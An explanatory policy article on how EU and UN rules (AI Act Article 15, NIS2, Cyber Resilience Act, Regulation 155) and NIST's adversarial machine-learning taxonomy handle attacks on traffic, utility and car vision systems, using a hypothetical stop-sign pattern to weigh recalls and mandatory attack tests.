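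A network that detects dangerous pressure in a gas main and closes a valve would qualify as a safety component. One that times traffic lights to shorten queues probably wouldn't, as long as separate equipment prevents conflicting green lights, as it did at the Dutch junctions, but it might if a false queue could delay ambulances. A network that forecasts travel times for a roadside display is even less likely to qualify. Under recital 55 of the original Act, components used solely for cybersecurity aren't safety components, which seems to exclude most intrusion detectors. Many of the city systems that researchers have attacked may therefore fall outside Article 15.

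Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on this list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under other EU safety laws. Systems already in use on these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For example, a city authority that installs a listed system in November 2027 has almost three years to comply, while a private water company could use the same system indefinitely without complying, unless its design changes significantly.

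Providers of these traffic and utility systems can assess their own products. According to the European Union's amendment, biometric systems are the only ones on the current high-risk list that may need an outside assessor.

The NIS2 Directive, a broader EU law that also matters for cities, covers larger suppliers of water and energy. It also covers road authorities that control traffic, unless traffic management is a non-essential part of a public body's work. These operators must manage cyber risks and send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. If a traffic system detects a queue that isn't there and this adds ten seconds to the average wait at one junction, the incident might not be significant enough to report.

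The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of connected products, such as cameras and roadside units, but not to makers of type-approved cars. Since September 2026, makers have had 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of their other duties begin in December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. One condition is that the maker must show in its declaration that the system achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires, so someone still has to decide what level is enough.

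### What NIST offers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a common vocabulary for attacks on machine-learning systems. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and gives each type a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. A city could use these codes in a tender to ask bidders which attacks they have tested their systems against.

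The taxonomy lists three families of defence that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of the network mathematically. All three reduce accuracy and require extra computing, and formal verification doesn't yet scale well to large networks. Detecting an adversarial example is about as hard as classifying it correctly, but Article 15 lists detection among the measures a maker may have to take, as if it were a separate and perhaps easier task.

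Vassilev and colleagues deliberately don't say how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on how the system is used. A regulator can use their work to describe an attack test, but not to choose the pass mark.

### A pattern that hides stop signs

Suppose that in March a researcher sends a carmaker a video showing that a printed pattern on a stop sign keeps the company's cars from detecting the sign. The carmaker's own tests confirm that the pattern works on nine out of ten approaches.

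Under Regulation 155, the maker must assess the finding, keep its risk assessment up to date and respond "within a reasonable timeframe" to threats that require it. It must also report to the approval authority at least once a year, "or more frequently if relevant". If it sent its last report in February and considered the pattern unimportant, it could wait eleven months to report it. That delay would be hard to defend because the pattern works on the maker's own cars, so it couldn't rely on the 6.67% average from the NDSS 2025 test of commercial cars.

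Different authorities may have certified a carmaker's processes and approved its car. GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2026 industry proposal that would require the carmaker to include all of these authorities in its reports.

The authority can order the maker to fix an ineffective defence, and can withdraw the certificate or the vehicle's approval. Regulation 155 has no recall procedure of its own, but in the EU, general vehicle law requires a maker to inform the authorities immediately if a vehicle poses a serious risk, and to correct the problem, with a recall if necessary.

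In the United States, a maker must notify the federal road-safety regulator within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. It must also notify owners and fix the defect free of charge. If a car misreads a road sign that someone has altered, the maker might argue that the car itself has no defect. Fiat Chrysler's 2015 recall of about 1.4 million vehicles, after researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, is a partial precedent against that argument. But the researchers had broken into the car's electronics, and a regulator might treat an altered sign differently. The case for a recall is stronger for a robotaxi, which has no driver to notice the sign.

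The repair will probably be a retrained network sent to the cars as a software update. In the US, such an update can still count as a recall, as it did for Waymo's 3,871 vehicles. Under Regulation 155, the maker must notify the authority of any change that affects the car's cybersecurity performance, and the authority can ask for another test.

The maker must then confirm in its reports that its defences still work. Testing the new network with the researcher's pattern would reveal little if the maker had trained the network on it, but the Regulation doesn't specifically require an adaptive attack, which would be designed to defeat the updated network. It also doesn't require the maker to warn competitors, whose cars might miss the same sign.

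### Should the law require an attack test?

Under Regulation 155, the carmaker identifies the risks, rates them and does most of the testing. A mandatory attack test would hold every carmaker to the same minimum, much as crash tests do, and would let buyers compare products. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results from different studies routinely cannot be compared because the field lacks reliable benchmarks. They also observe that formal verification is so expensive that aviation and cryptography use it mainly where regulations require it. Carmakers may likewise put off costly security work until a law requires it.

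The main objection to a fixed test is that it would soon be out of date. For example, the 2017 finding that altered stop signs didn't fool standard detectors held for less than a year. Makers would also train their networks on the test patterns, so their cars could pass and still be vulnerable to new ones. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) reports a similar concern from a UN workshop, which concluded that the Regulation's main impact had come from its risk-analysis requirements and that Annex 5 shouldn't become a checklist.

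A test might also use the wrong attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation studied in most research papers.

The law could instead specify the test procedure but not the patterns. Independent testers would get the car's neural network, a set number of days and permission to adapt their attack to its defences. This would avoid relying on a list that becomes outdated. Vassilev and colleagues think such testing can make attacks too difficult for many would-be attackers, but they warn against relying on it alone. Regulation 155 already offers a way to introduce the test, because it requires authorities to share their assessment methods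 and minimum performance levels with each other. One country could adopt the procedure and others could examine it.

The results would depend on the testers, however. Suppose a skilled team finds a working pattern against a vulnerable car 60% of the time. Two teams that test the same car independently would then disagree in

$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$$

of cases. Countries that apply the Regulation normally accept each other's approvals, so a maker could look for the most lenient laboratory. With three independent teams, the chance that all of them miss the weakness falls to $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, but the test costs three times as much.

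A short fixed test for known attacks, followed by an open-ended one, would probably work better than either alone. The fixed part would catch makers who had done nothing, and the open part would make it harder to prepare only for the test. Researchers have not yet designed an attack test that is repeatable enough for a legal pass mark but still changes as attackers improve.
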